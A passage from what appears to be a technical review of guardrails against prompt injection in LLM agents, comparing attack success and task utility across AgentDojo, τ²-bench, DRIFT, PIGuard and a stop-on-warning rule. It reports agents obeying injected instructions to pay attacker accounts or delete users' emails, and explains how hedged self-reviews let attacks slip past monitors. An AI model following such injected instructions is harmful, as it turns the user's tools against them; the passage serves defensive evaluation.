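The executed rate can also be too low, because it leaves out harm in cases that AgentDojo didn't report. Some agents sent money to an account already in the transaction history, as in the example of account B. Yu and colleagues found such payments in 8 of 288 attack cases with Gemma (2.8%) and 11 of 140 with Llama (7.9%). If the cases were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 0 to 10 points. In 9 of 560 office cases, Llama also deleted some of the user's emails or files on the attacker's orders, although the attack as a whole failed. With both models, the gate blocked what its rules covered, but the models may not be equally likely to do harm that the rules permit.

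A second benchmark, τ²-bench, tests whether customer-service agents follow a written company policy. With the same ten airline rules, the share of the agent's changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for Gemma and from 86.9% to 7.1% for Llama. Task success rose from 39.2% to 47.6% for Gemma and from 22.8% to 46.8% for Llama.

Llama made 28 changes over 250 runs, down from 413, which makes its gain look less impressive. It succeeded in 117 of those runs, so at least 89 successes involved no change. Much of the gain must have come from tasks where the right outcome was to leave the customer's booking alone.

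### Guardrails that need the model's cooperation

Some defences work only if the model responds to them in the right way. One such defence repeats the user's request after any text from outside. In Hempel and colleagues' comparison, it cut the attack success rate from 28.3% to 14.4% for Qwen3.6-35B, but only from 47.0% to 44.6% for GPT-4.1.

A guardrail can depend on the model even if the rule it enforces is strict. Many agents review their own plans before acting. Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, examined five common agent frameworks and found that none stopped the agent by default when the review raised a warning. Wang added a rule that stops the agent in that case. The table gives attack success on 27 AgentDojo tasks. Wang's attacks differ from AgentDojo's own, so these rates aren't comparable with the ones above.

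| Base model | Warning only recorded | Warning stops the agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.7% | 2.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.7% | 2.5% |
| Grok-4 | 76.8% | 47.3% |
| All runs pooled | 56.2% | 15.4% |

The pooled rate of 15.4% is about six times the rate for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and a third of the rate for Grok-4, so it doesn't represent any of the three models. It also depends on how many runs used each model. If half the runs had used Grok-4, the pooled rate would have been about 25% with no change in any model's behaviour.

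Wang's explanation is that Grok-4 often hedged in its reviews, so the software couldn't find a clear verdict. In 87% of Grok-4's protected runs, it found no warning that it could act on. Wang describes the chance of stopping an attack as the product of two probabilities: $p_d$, that the review detects the danger, and $p_e$, that the software then stops the agent. Grok-4's results suggest a third factor, the probability $r$ that the software can read the warning:

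$$\Pr(\text{attack stopped}) = p_d \, r \, p_e.$$

If the review detects 90% of attacks and every readable warning stops the agent, the guardrail stops 90% of attacks when $r = 1$ but only 18% when $r = 0.2$. The explanation fits the results but may be incomplete, because Grok-4 may also have missed some attacks. A review that clearly called a dangerous plan safe would probably leave the same record as an unreadable one.

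The failure depended on the tasks as well as the model, so a developer who tested either Grok-4 or the related Grok-4.3 only on Wang's own set of 50 tasks would have missed it. On those tasks, with the rule on, the attack success rate was 0.9% for Grok-4 and zero for Grok-4.3. On a larger set of 200 tasks, the rates were 0.6% for Grok-4 and 31.7% for Grok-4.3. Grok-4 then failed on AgentDojo.

### What protection costs

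*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses language models in three parts of a defence. One model plans the tool calls from the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside. Another checks calls that depart from the plan, and a third removes conflicting instructions from the agent's memory. The attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 51.7% to 1.7% with GPT-4o and from 30.7% to 1.4% with GPT-4o-mini.

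The tool-call rules raised utility under attack with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 48.3% to 50.9%. A defence can have this effect because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions often abandons the user's task. But benign utility with GPT-4o-mini fell from 63.6% to 57.3%. As base models get better at ignoring attacks, the defence can recover less utility, but it can still interfere with ordinary tasks.

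*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the DRIFT defence on an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded in 0.3% of cases both with and without DRIFT. But DRIFT cut benign utility from 70.2% to 45.6%, so the agent completed 14 fewer of the 57 tasks.

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 tasks contain an attack. By Li and colleagues' figures, DRIFT would prevent about three successful attacks with GPT-4o-mini and cause about 60 tasks to fail. By Ma and colleagues' figures for Claude Haiku 4.5, it would prevent practically none of the fixed attacks and cause about 240 tasks to fail. One successful attack can do more damage than dozens of failed tasks, so the defence may be worth having with GPT-4o-mini. It is hard to justify with Claude Haiku 4.5 unless stronger attacks are a real danger there.

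Even for a single model, the loss of utility is uncertain. Ma and colleagues found that DRIFT lowered GPT-4o-mini's benign utility by 18 points, about three times the drop that Li and colleagues had measured. Ma and colleagues left out AgentDojo's office tasks, which may account for part of the gap.

Tests with fixed attacks can also hide differences between models. PIGuard, a classifier that looks for injected instructions, reduced the success rate of the fixed attacks to zero on every model. When Ma and colleagues adapted the attacks to each defended agent, the success rate rose to 28.0% with GPT-4o-mini but only 4.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. PIGuard and a similar classifier also cut benign utility by a quarter to a half on every model.

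A gate that uses no language model also makes agents less useful, and the loss depends heavily on the task. With Gemma, Yu and colleagues' gate reduced benign utility by 5 percentage points on the travel service but by 76 on Slack, from 90.5% to 14.3%. The loss is greatest when users want the agent to act on names or links it finds by reading, because the rules block targets the user hasn't named.

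### Retesting when the base model changes

Developers often replace an agent's base model, but they don't have to repeat every test when they do. If a gate uses fixed rules and no language model, it makes the same decision on a given call and set of facts whichever model the agent uses. A developer can check those decisions once, using inserted calls, as Muruaga did, or recordings of earlier runs.

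The checks do need repeating when the tools change. In one version of Yu and colleagues' Slack rules, a rule checked an argument called "recipient" on tools that had no such argument, so it never blocked anything, and changing the base model would not have fixed it. All 15 attacks that succeeded against that version did so because of this error.

When the base model changes, anything it has to write for the guardrail needs a new test. For a guardrail like Wang's, the developer can run the new model on the kinds of task the agent will do and count how many of its reviews contain a readable verdict. The software's response to an unreadable verdict also matters. Kairos treats an unreadable decision from its judge as a refusal, whereas Wang's software let Grok-4 continue. If most of Grok-4's verdicts really were unreadable, stopping it each time would have made it nearly useless on those tasks,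 but the developer would have noticed the fault at once.

When the model changes, testers have to measure utility again both with and without the guardrail, as in a crossed design, because the new model may be better at the tasks or already resist most attacks. Small benchmarks give only rough estimates. AgentDojo has 97 tasks, so at a true utility of 80%, the 95% interval extends about 8 points in each direction. That is precise enough to detect a loss like the one on Claude Haiku 4.5, but a loss of 5 points could easily be missed.

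Security tests should include attacks adapted to the new model, since the old ones may fail for reasons unrelated to the guardrail. The developer should also compare what the agent changed with what the user asked for, even in cases the benchmark counts as safe. Yu and colleagues found the unwanted payments and deletions by checking more than the benchmark's result.

Yu and colleagues conclude that an operator can change the agent's model without recompiling the rules, but they claim this only for the two models they tested. Hempel and colleagues note that a provider may update a hosted model without changing its name, so developers who rely on one need to repeat the tests from time to time even if they don't switch models.
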